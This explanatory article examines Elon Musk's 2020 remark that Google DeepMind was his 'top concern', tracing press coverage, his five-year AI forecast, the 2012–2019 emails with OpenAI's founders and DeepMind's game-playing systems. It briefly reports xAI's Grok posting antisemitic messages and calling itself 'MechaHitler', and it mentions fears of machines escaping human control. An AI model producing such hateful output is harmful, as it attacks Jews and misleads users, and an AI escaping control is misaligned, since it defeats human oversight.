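# Elon Musk's 2020 remark that DeepMind was his "top concern" in AI

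## What Musk said in July 2020 and how it was received

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned about artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. In July 2020 he told The New York Times that his "top concern" in AI was DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns. Maureen Dowd interviewed him. getAbstract, a service that summarises books and articles, identifies her as a columnist for the paper. Three years earlier she had written a long article on Musk and AI for Vanity Fair, which Fortune (2017) recommended. According to getAbstract's summary of a Dowd essay on Musk's fears, he worried that well-meaning people such as his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder, might build something destructive by accident. His worry about Google was therefore not new in 2020, but it made headlines that he named DeepMind as his main concern.

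Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis led it when Musk made his remark. In April 2023 Google merged its core AI research team with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge (Fortune, 2023). He stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026 to become the unit's chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, now leads the laboratory as senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

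Musk was an early investor in DeepMind. In December 2015 he, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI, one of DeepMind's main competitors, as a nonprofit AI laboratory. He had left OpenAI's board by the time of the interview.

Both laboratories say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though usage varies. A news report carried by Euronext defined AGI as the stage at which computers "in essence become as smart as humans", while Windows Central described a system with abilities like those of humans, "but better". Musk's remarks on DeepMind, as quoted by reporters, do not include the term.

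### The wording of the remark

Lieser's article for the American magazine The National Interest, *Elon Musk Warns That AI Could Overtake Humanity in 5 Years*, gave the fullest version of the remark. Lieser wrote that DeepMind was Musk's "top concern" and quoted his reason, "Just the nature of the AI that they're building", which Musk described as "one that crushes all humans at all games". He added, "I mean, it's basically the plotline in 'WarGames.'" *WarGames* is a 1983 film about a military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war.

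The first statement quotes Musk directly only for the words "top concern". The reporter wrote the rest of that sentence, including the description of DeepMind as a "highly secretive" laboratory under Hassabis and Google, so it does not show that Musk accused DeepMind of secrecy. In the words that are certainly his, Musk objected to the kind of AI that DeepMind was building.

The short quotation also doesn't make clear what Musk was comparing DeepMind with. Business Insider's *Elon Musk compares Google's DeepMind AI to 'WarGames'* (2020) interpreted the remark as meaning that DeepMind worried him more than any other company working on AI. That is the natural reading and a fairly modest one, since a person can worry most about one company without thinking it likely to do great harm. The claim became stronger as it was repeated. UkrINTEI's *Elon Musk believes that DeepMind startup poses a threat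 to humanity*, an item on a Ukrainian institute's website, came by way of Forbes and a site called Securitylab. In that version, DeepMind's AI is "currently the most dangerous for humanity", and the verb "crushes" has become "destroy".

Business Insider itself made only slight changes, dropping "Just" from the start of the sentence about games and "I mean" from the start of the one about the film. The meaning is the same, but the trimmed version sounds more like a prepared statement, which matters a little for how literally to take "all humans at all games".

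### The other claims in the interview

Musk also explained why he thought people underrate AI. He said that very clever people don't believe a computer could ever match their own intelligence, and he called this "hubris and obviously false". Even if he is right about the doubters' psychology, that gives no reason to expect such a computer soon, because a person can hold a correct opinion out of vanity.

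A blunter remark by Musk, easily confused with this one, was circulating at about the same time. Gamepressure's *Elon Musk Warns Against AI* quoted him as saying that such doubters are "way dumber than they think they are". It credited the quotation to Business Insider and did not mention the Dowd interview.

According to Lieser, Musk said his experience with AI at Tesla made him confident that the world was heading towards AI "vastly smarter than humans" and that the time frame was "less than five years from now". He added that this "doesn't mean that everything goes to hell in five years", only that "things get unstable or weird".

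Musk's forecast of a vastly smarter AI was about the field as a whole and drew on what he had seen at Tesla. He did not say in the quoted passages that DeepMind would build it. His complaint about DeepMind was about systems that beat people at games, and either claim could be right without the other.

### What the press made of it

Most outlets emphasized the forecast. Cuthbertson (2020) reported it in The Independent on Monday 27 July, in *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'*, and never mentioned DeepMind. Lieser also opened with the forecast and didn't mention the "top concern" remark until the sixth paragraph. In India, Swarajya's *Artificial Intelligence Will Be Vastly Smarter Than Humans Within Five Years* (2020) followed on 28 July. It said the interview took place "over the weekend", which means 25 or 26 July. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk* (2020),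 a story from the news agency IANS, appeared a day later with an almost identical opening sentence. Business Insider was the exception, mentioning DeepMind and the film in its headline on 27 July.

Some of these reports went further than Musk's quoted words. Swarajya and The Free Press Journal both reported him as claiming that AI would be vastly smarter than "any human", a stronger claim than his quoted "than humans" because it includes the best mathematician and the best surgeon as well as the average person. Cuthbertson treated the forecast as a date for the technological singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and then rapidly pulls ahead, and compared it with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate of about 2045. Musk's quoted words do not mention a singularity. The subheading of Cuthbertson's article described an "existential threat" as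 drawing much closer, although the article included Musk's assurance that five years would not bring disaster.

The articles also differed in what they said about Musk's ties to AI companies. Lieser said in the second paragraph that Musk had co-founded OpenAI and had been an early investor in DeepMind. Cuthbertson mentioned only the OpenAI tie, which made sense because the article did not mention DeepMind. Neither said that Musk had since left OpenAI's board, so readers could easily have taken him for one of its current leaders. The summary points at the top of Business Insider's article identified Musk as the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX but mentioned neither tie. Business Insider had described both ten weeks earlier in *Facebook's head of AI says Elon Musk 'has no idea'* (2020).

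The omission matters because the ties could make a reader trust the warning more or less. An early investor may know things about a company that outsiders do not, but a founder of a competing laboratory has a reason to criticize it. Someone who had only Business Insider's summary points could not consider either possibility.

Neither Lieser nor Cuthbertson included a reply from DeepMind, from Google or from any AI researcher.

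### The quarrel with Jerome Pesenti

A well-known attack on Musk's understanding of AI came earlier the same year, before the Dowd interview. On Wednesday 13 May 2020, Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's head of AI, wrote on Twitter that on the subject of AI, Musk "has no idea what he is talking about". Pesenti was responding to a CNBC article on Musk's standing among AI researchers. Musk replied "Facebook sucks" the next day, according to Fox News.

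Pesenti had argued that there was "no such thing as AGI" and that "we are nowhere near matching human intelligence". In a further tweet, which The Next Web reproduced, he called AGI "a meaningless concept" and disputed the idea that it was "gonna be upon us very quickly". He added that AI carried many risks but that Musk talked about the wrong ones. In his view, the idea of machines taking over was a distraction from real problems such as fairness.

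These objections are less consistent with each other than Pesenti may have thought. If AGI is a meaningless concept, it makes no sense to say how far off it is. He could still say that machines were nowhere near human abilities, but that is a factual claim that time could test. The point about priorities is separate, since a person might accept Musk's entire forecast and still think that unfair lending or hiring software deserved more attention in 2020.

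Pesenti told The Independent, for its article *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism*, that he was giving his "personal opinion". Facebook declined to comment. The article also quoted anonymous researchers. One, at a British university, admitted instinctively disliking Musk "because he makes up such nonsense", but added, "then he delivers such extraordinary things". This is weak evidence of how specialists saw Musk shortly before he spoke to Dowd, because it comes from a few anonymous researchers and an executive whose employer competed with both DeepMind and OpenAI.

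### The five-year forecast at its deadline

"Less than five years" from the last weekend of July 2020 runs out in the last week of July 2025. In April 2024, Musk gave a later date, telling Nicolai Tangen, who heads the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI "smarter than any one human" would probably arrive around the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2024). The new prediction also set a lower bar, "smarter" rather than "vastly smarter". Fortune observed that Musk's forecasts often prove premature, especially when he has a related product to sell. By 2024 he had such a product, the chatbot Grok, made by his own AI company, xAI.

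He presented a new version, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025, about two weeks before the five years were up. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported his claims that it was the smartest AI in the world and smarter than "almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". The comparison with students is useful evidence because Musk was launching a product and had every reason to exaggerate, yet it did not extend to professors or the ablest students. He would probably have made a stronger claim for an AI vastly smarter than humans.

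The prediction that things would get "unstable or weird" is harder to judge, because Musk didn't say what would count. A sympathetic judge could count what happened the day before the launch, when Grok posted attacks on Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI's staff had to delete the posts. But Musk had predicted instability from AI far cleverer than people, and a company can fail to control a chatbot that isn't clever.

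AGIRecord, an anonymous website that tracks the accuracy of AI predictions, lists Musk's forecast as incorrect because the leading systems of 2025 beat people on many narrow tests but did not surpass any single human across arbitrary tasks. The conclusion seems right, though AGIRecord judged the forecast by common definitions of general intelligence, a term Musk had not used.

### What "vastly smarter" could mean

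How badly the forecast failed depends on what "smarter" means. If it means knowing more, across more subjects, than any one person can, Musk was roughly on time. Grok 4 and its competitors arguably met that standard in July 2025, since nobody has graduate-level knowledge of every discipline. But a good library also holds more knowledge than any reader, and few people would call a library smart. Most would expect a smarter system to also reason with its knowledge better than the most capable people do, and the systems of mid-2025 did not do so in every field.

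Musk's later forecasts distinguish between AI smarter than any individual human and AI smarter than all of humanity together. Arise News' *Elon Musk* reports that he expects the first "by the end of this year" and the second by about 2030 or 2031. The article is undated, but its headline puts the second event five years away, so his remarks are probably from 2026. By these revised dates, his 2020 forecast was up to 17 months too early if he meant individual humans, and roughly five years too early if he meant humanity as a whole. In the second case, he still thought the event was about five years away in 2026, as he had when he spoke to Dowd.

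Musk has repeated the second version. He wrote on the social network X that AI would probably surpass the sum of human intelligence, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years* reported the time as within five years. He told The Economist much the same, adding that AI would be able to do everything better than humans "apart from being human, perhaps". *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*, by the business commentator Bersin, focuses on that exception and argues that being human is what intelligence is about. If he is right, no test result could settle the matter, and a forecast like Musk's could never come true. That seems too strong, because people judge one another's intelligence by what they can work out and get done, and it is hard to see why machines should be judged differently.

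By late 2026 that ordinary standard favours Musk much more than it did at the deadline. The best AI systems now outdo specialists at many demanding intellectual tasks, and a single system can do so in several fields. Someone who reads "vastly smarter" as a claim about such tasks could say that Musk was right in substance but a year or so early. If the phrase means smarter in every respect, his prediction still fails, at least according to the people who build the systems. In an August 2026 note to staff, which Google published in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand". This implies that AI has yet to equal people, let alone vastly surpass them in every respect, although Hassabis may define AGI more strictly than others do.

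In a message the same day, Pichai credited Hassabis with the view that the world is "in the foothills of the singularity". Cuthbertson had compared Musk's date with an estimate of 2045 for the singularity, and Pesenti had scoffed at the idea that machines would soon match people. Musk got the year wrong, but he now looks closer than either of them on how fast the field would move.

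## Musk's dealings with DeepMind from 2012 to 2019

Musk had known Hassabis for about eight years when he named DeepMind as his top concern. They met at a conference in 2012, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an article by Musk's biographer. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 80 people, describes a later conversation over lunch in the cafeteria at SpaceX's headquarters, after a tour that Hassabis had arranged. Musk explained that he wanted to colonize Mars so that people could escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them there and destroy humanity on Mars too.

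In this version Musk was speechless, because he had not thought of that danger. He soon invested about $5 million in DeepMind to be closer to the technology, which broke his informal rule against putting money into companies he didn't run.

Dowd told the story differently in her 2017 Vanity Fair article. In her version, Musk himself brought up hostile AI as one reason for having a refuge on Mars, and an amused Hassabis answered that the AI would simply follow. Musk also told her that he had invested to see how fast AI was improving, not for the return. Both versions rest on memories of a conversation several years old, and they differ on who first mentioned the danger. In both, Hassabis did not try to reassure a very rich potential investor. Dowd knew about Musk's history with DeepMind by 2017, so she may have been the one who brought up the company in 2020.

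### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Musk boasted to Larry Page about his stake in DeepMind and may have prompted Google to buy the company, according to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Musk later opposed the sale.

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, but by the end of 2012 Google and Facebook were both trying to buy it. Metz and colleagues report that the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but would not agree to these conditions. Google bought the company in 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, depending on the report.

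Musk tried to talk Hassabis out of selling DeepMind to Google, then tried to outbid Google. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he told Hassabis, according to Isaacson's account, as reported by Fortune (2023). According to Business Insider, Musk and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise money for their own bid, which never reached DeepMind's board. Mallaby writes that DeepMind rejected a bid from Musk in early 2014. Both accounts could be true if Hassabis turned him down before the board saw anything. Saying that Musk tried to block the sale would be too strong, as he was a minor shareholder, who made a profit on the deal, and nothing suggests that he could have stopped it.

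Musk's complaint at that stage was about Page. He thought well enough of Hassabis to want to own the company Hassabis ran, and *Book review* dates his dislike of Hassabis to 2014, after the rejection. Hassabis had chosen Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Mallaby's harsh explanation of Musk's bitterness is that Musk wanted nobody to build AI if he could not build it himself. That is hard to reconcile with Musk then helping to fund another laboratory to build it.

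### The safety board meeting of August 2015

The oversight board that DeepMind's founders had demanded met only once, on 14 August 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) lists Musk as a board member and Page, Hassabis, Google's Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman as attendees. Musk concluded that the board was "basically bullshit".

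Hassabis felt cheated for a different reason. Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman "had been invited to the SpaceX gathering in good faith", listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis by backing OpenAI.

Emails from that summer support part of this complaint. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that probably nobody could stop people from developing AI, so he would like "someone other than Google to do it first", a line that Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* also quotes. On 24 June, Altman sent a plan for a new laboratory, with Musk among five people governing it, and Musk answered, "Agree on all". Musk had therefore agreed to the outline of a competitor seven weeks before he met DeepMind's leaders, so his disappointment with the meeting can't have given him the idea. This doesn't show whether he used anything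 he learned there, but Altman's plan can't have drawn on the meeting because he wrote it before the board met.

OpenAI's launch on 11 December made relations worse. That morning Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to "try to kill it". The claim was hearsay, but it shows that OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind as a threat from the first day.

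### The private messages of 2016 and 2017

Most of these emails became public through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. One of the emails came from Hassabis.

On 2 January 2016 he emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket and to object to interviews in which Musk and Altman had praised open-sourcing AI, meaning publishing it for anyone to use. He presumed Musk realized that this was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem", and wrote that there were many good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to a blog post, *Should AI Be Open?*, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Early published copies of the email hid the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) includes the copy from the trial record, which shows it.

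Musk forwarded the email to his fellow OpenAI founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever summarized the concern in the blog post: if AI at some point improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He answered that OpenAI would share less as it came closer to building AI, and that for the time being sharing everything helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", privately accepting a good part of Hassabis's argument within a month of OpenAI's launch.

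His tone about DeepMind sharpened in February. On the 19th he told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it would likely pass 10% in two or three years, though it might not exceed 50%. Two days later, when Brockman asked how much to pay recruits, Musk told him to offer more, because without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

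Musk didn't explain the last phrase. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* takes it as a description of Hassabis's outlook, though the "one mind" could equally be a machine. The phrase has some basis in Mallaby's biography, which says Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton", in this case a single project with no competitors, offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined elite scientists working on it together in a secluded research centre. Hassabis saw this as a way to avoid a careless race, but an outsider, particularly one whose bid he had turned down, could easily see it as a plan for one group to run the world.

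In a 2016 email to Brockman and Sutskever, sent after a dinner with Hassabis that he called "extremely alarming", Musk complained that DeepMind was "playing the Super Bowl" while OpenAI was "playing the Puppy Bowl", a television show in which puppies play with toys on a model football field. In a later email to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, he feared that OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up". The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* quotes both emails.

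In September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over whether to turn it into a company and who would control it. Musk proposed that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected that to change quickly, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence on a large board. Brockman and Sutskever objected in a letter to him on 20 September: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could choose to "become a dictator".

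Brockman and Sutskever wrote the words about Hassabis that Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* attributed to Musk. Their letter described what Musk believed and was meant to persuade him, so it is weaker evidence of his views than the messages he wrote himself. Still, the argument could persuade him only if he recognized the fear as his own. He replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that this was "the final straw", but he did not dispute what they had said about Hassabis.

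### Zilis's plea and Musk's departure from OpenAI's board

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", after Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI founder who had moved to Tesla, sent him a chart showing that Google dominated research papers. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research. He put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at around $250 million, excluding computing. Musk agreed, but thought that even with Tesla's money OpenAI had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

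On 16 February Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and was close to Musk, asked him to act directly against Hassabis. She wrote that there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down", and that slowing him down was the only clearly good action she could see. She thought Musk underestimated his ability to influence Hassabis. Musk suggested talking by phone that night and added, "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way."

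PC Gamer likened Zilis's message to the talk of a mob boss, which seems unfair. She wrote of "influence", and slowing a competitor could mean anything from a friendly conversation to hiring away its staff. But the messages don't show which she meant, and in his answer Musk doubted that he had the power to do it but didn't object to the aim. Zilis also passed on rumours from Altman and others, including one that some people at DeepMind met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they feared Hassabis might spy on them. The Verge rightly treats these as no more than rumours.

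Musk's resignation from OpenAI's board took effect on 20 February. *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) reported the next day that, according to OpenAI, he was leaving to avoid conflicts with his work at Tesla. Metz and colleagues say he quit because Altman and others resisted his plan to take control of the laboratory and combine it with Tesla. The Decoder calls the official explanation "highly sanitized". It was incomplete but not false, because Musk intended to develop AI at Tesla instead and so did have a conflict of interest. He kept in touch with OpenAI's leaders, and Zilis continued to send him news of its work. Five weeks after the announcement, she had to remind him that he was still technically a director because he had never sent a resignation email.

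### "Humanity's future is in the hands of Demis"

That November Musk wrote that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI as an "effective counterweight" to DeepMind and would try through Tesla, which had at least "a dark horse chance to keep Google honest". He raised the point again on 26 December 2018 in an email to Sutskever and Brockman, copied to Altman and Zilis, with the subject line "I feel I should reiterate".

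Musk put the probability of OpenAI being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at 0%, "Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately, "or forget it". He wrote, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis", and linked to a New York Times article about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself to play chess better than any person or earlier program. "And they are doing a lot more than this," he added. He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX, and ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

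OpenAI (2024) published the email when it first answered Musk's lawsuit but blacked out Hassabis's name, so readers had to guess which person Musk thought held humanity's future. The index of trial documents in The Tech Emails Files now gives the full line and its date.

Of Musk's known writings, this email is the closest to what he told Dowd 19 months later. Both times he pointed to DeepMind's success at games and drew a very large conclusion from it. The email also helps explain why anyone would fear a program for being good at chess. The phrase "a lot more than this" suggests that Musk saw the games as a sample of what DeepMind could do, and that the rest of its work worried him more. His quoted words in 2020 don't include that reasoning.

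Unlike in his interview with Dowd, Musk was writing to people he wanted to alarm, about their own laboratory, and his subject was money. When they evidently did not agree, he wrote again a few days later that OpenAI would "only get further behind" and advised them to "always overestimate competitors", as he had in February 2016. Someone who overestimates competitors on principle will tend to describe them as more dangerous than he has evidence for, and Musk probably still had the habit when he spoke to Dowd. His fear could still be sincere, but "0%" and "humanity's future" are poor guides to the careful estimate he would have given if asked.

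Musk's judgement was close to right about money. OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and far more later, and in October 2020 Altman was still writing that it could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", according to the archive headlines in Internal Tech Emails. Musk was wrong about who would lead, as became clear within four years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google hurried to respond. Around 2019, DeepMind had underestimated how much AI would gain from scale, and it fell behind for a while. Musk's email compared budgets, talent and results in games. DeepMind was ahead on those measures, but they did not cover OpenAI's existing work on language, where Altman had told Musk nine days earlier that it was making "fast progress".

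The last message about Hassabis from these years dates from March 2019, when Altman told Musk that he had "some mild Demis updates to share". They agreed to talk by phone.

### Power, distrust and the race

These messages express several fears that should be considered separately because they call for different remedies. One is that a single company would hold too much power. Musk put this most clearly in April 2016, when one of Dowd's colleagues at The New York Times asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg's criticism of his warnings. Musk wrote back that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". That principle applies to every company, and the terms Musk sought in 2017 are hard to reconcile with it, even though he promised that his control would fade.

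Whether Musk distrusted Hassabis personally is a separate question. Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times" and was "very consistent and fixated". At a dinner about AI with Altman, the first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking was, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Brockman was a defendant in the case, and his stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $20 billion, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, so he had a strong interest in making Musk look obsessive. He had also shared the worry, writing "So do we" in a 2017 letter. But the emails support his account of how often the subject came up, though Musk's question at dinner didn't amount to accusing Hassabis of being evil.

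Musk gave little reason for his distrust. Mallaby reports that Musk called Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Hassabis's own studio did make the game, but that is worthless as evidence of his character, and Musk may have been joking. In his released messages, Musk doesn't accuse Hassabis of any specific misdeed. Axios describes Hassabis as more interested in curing disease and making scientific discoveries than in the dominance Musk feared. The Decoder reported that Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher, called most of the emails' claims about the company "absolute rubbish". De Freitas knew DeepMind from the inside, though he could hardly be neutral about it.

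Musk wrote far more about the fear of losing a race than about either of his other fears. The emails about salaries, the Puppy Bowl, Tesla's cash and the 0% estimate are all about falling behind. More money or better recruits would have addressed that fear, but changing DeepMind's leader would not have. A new leader would also have done little about the fear of concentrated power, since Google would still have owned the laboratory.

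In what he wrote about DeepMind between 2016 and 2019, Musk hardly mentions a machine escaping human control, the danger in *WarGames* and in the story about Mars. That may partly reflect which messages became public. The lawyers were fighting over OpenAI's structure and funding, so they had little reason to put his thoughts on runaway machines in evidence.

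## Whether the games claim and the WarGames comparison hold up

Musk's emails from 2016 to 2019 were mostly about DeepMind's lead over competitors and the person running it. In 2020 he complained about its technology, "the nature of the AI that they're building". DeepMind had made its name with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. The system tries a move without being told which one is right, gets a reward some time later, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. In self-play, the system plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does and is always about the right strength to learn from.

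### How AlphaZero learns a game

AlphaZero, the program in the newspaper article that Musk sent to OpenAI's leaders in December 2018, is the clearest example. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules of chess. It had no human games to study and was not told that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

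Its main component is a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers that start out random. Given a position, the network produces a probability p for each possible move and a single number v, its estimate of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before it moves, the program searches hundreds of possible continuations, mostly those the network rates highly and partly those the search has seldom tried. The moves it explored most get the highest probabilities in a new set, π, which is normally better than the network's first guess because it draws on the search.

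AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result, z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then changes the network's numbers, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's estimate was far from the actual result. If it gave a position 0.2 and the player then lost, the term is 1.44, but an estimate of −0.8 would have made it 0.04. The second term moves the network's first guesses towards the moves the search favoured, and the last keeps the numbers in θ from growing too large. The adjusted network plays the next games, and its improved searches give it better moves to imitate.

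After four hours of this, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program, though running on 5,000 specialised chips let it play a great many games in that time. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, despite examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. A version trained on shogi, or Japanese chess, beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws, and one trained on Go beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 to 40.

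### "All humans at all games"

For these board games, "crushes" is fair. AlphaZero played other programs in the published matches, but programs had been beating the best people at chess since IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997. In Go, DeepMind overtook people in 2016, when AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero that began by studying human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol.

DeepMind then built MuZero, which was not given the rules of the games it played. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learns from experience to predict what it needs for planning. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games. It was also trained on 57 video games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, with uneven results. At *Breakout* it scored 864 to a human tester's 30. At *Montezuma's Revenge*,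 in which a player must do many things correctly before earning any points, it scored zero to the tester's 4,753. At *Skiing* it did worse than a player pressing buttons at random.

The best support for Musk's phrase is Agent57, which DeepMind announced in March 2020, four months before the interview. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) reported the first system to beat the standard human score on all 57 games. It learns strategies that range from seeking out anything new to only collecting points, and a separate part of the program identifies which of them is working in the current game. This helps in games like *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a system that only pursues points may never find any.

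But the standard human score is a low bar, as Badia and colleagues acknowledged. Researchers usually put Atari results on a scale where random play is 0% and the human tester's score is 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) placed the human world records on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%. MuZero's median was 2,041%, less than half that, though the two sets of games differ slightly. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) concluded that such systems, including Agent57, were still "far from the superhuman level".

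StarCraft II, a war game in which players build bases and command armies in real time, is a clearer counterexample. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues rated it above 99.8% of ranked players. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so up to 180 of them could have been as good as AlphaStar or better. Self-play alone hadn't been enough either. AlphaStar started by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, which by itself put it above 84% of players.

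The professionals who played against AlphaStar were impressed but not overwhelmed. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), Dario Wünsch said that it "doesn't feel superhuman", and Grzegorz Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. To make the contest fair, DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act, so its rank reflects strategy more than speed. Vinyals and colleagues noted that they had not tested whether people could learn to exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

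Other games remained out of reach in July 2020. MuZero's method did not directly address games with hidden cards, such as poker, although other groups' programs had beaten leading poker players. Taken literally, "all games" would also include football and charades, but Musk was talking to a journalist and should not be held to so literal a reading. It would have been accurate, and still remarkable, to say that the AI beat nearly everyone at many games.

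The phrase also suggests a single AI that does all of this, which DeepMind did not have. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each board game, and AlphaStar used a different network for each of the three "races" a StarCraft player can choose. DeepMind could reuse the learning method, and that is the sense in which *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong.

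By 2026 the trained systems themselves had become general. Google's Gemini, for example, is a single model that can hold a conversation, write software and attempt a hacking exercise. But Musk's phrase also requires a system to beat every human at each task.

### OpenAI's own game-playing AI

If this kind of AI was alarming, OpenAI had it too, and Musk had encouraged it. On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent him a progress report, which OpenAI (2024) published while fighting his lawsuit. One heading was "Self play as a key path to AGI". Sutskever called self-play "magical". He said rivals always give each other a challenge of the right difficulty, and the way to keep winning is to become more intelligent "without bound". Musk replied 13 minutes later, calling it "a great update". The next morning he wanted to find the cheapest way to ensure that computing power was "not a constraint".

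OpenAI's main test of the idea was Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Musk took a personal interest and, according to PC Gamer, called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get OpenAI a large discount on computing. On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the game, and that night Musk wrote to the other founders, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." The next step was a change of corporate structure, which they soon fell out over. OpenAI released emails that it chose to help its case, but Musk expressed this enthusiasm in his own words.

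In April 2019, more than a year after Musk had left OpenAI's board, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none in the full game of Dota 2. It was the first AI to beat the world champions of a competitive video game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it trained for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

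Like AlphaStar, it had limits. The match used 17 of the game's 117 characters, and programmers had written fixed rules for some decisions, such as the order in which to buy equipment. When OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams beat it. The percentage also somewhat overstates its strength, since 3,140 of the wins came when the human side abandoned the game.

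When Musk spoke to Dowd, OpenAI had beaten reigning world champions at a major video game and DeepMind had not, so the nature of the AI can't by itself explain why he singled out DeepMind. But the Dota years help explain why he took games so seriously. In his remark, he didn't give a reason why winning at games would lead to danger. Sutskever's report provides one, which is that a system that keeps getting better at outwitting rivals may become generally intelligent.

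### The plot of *WarGames*

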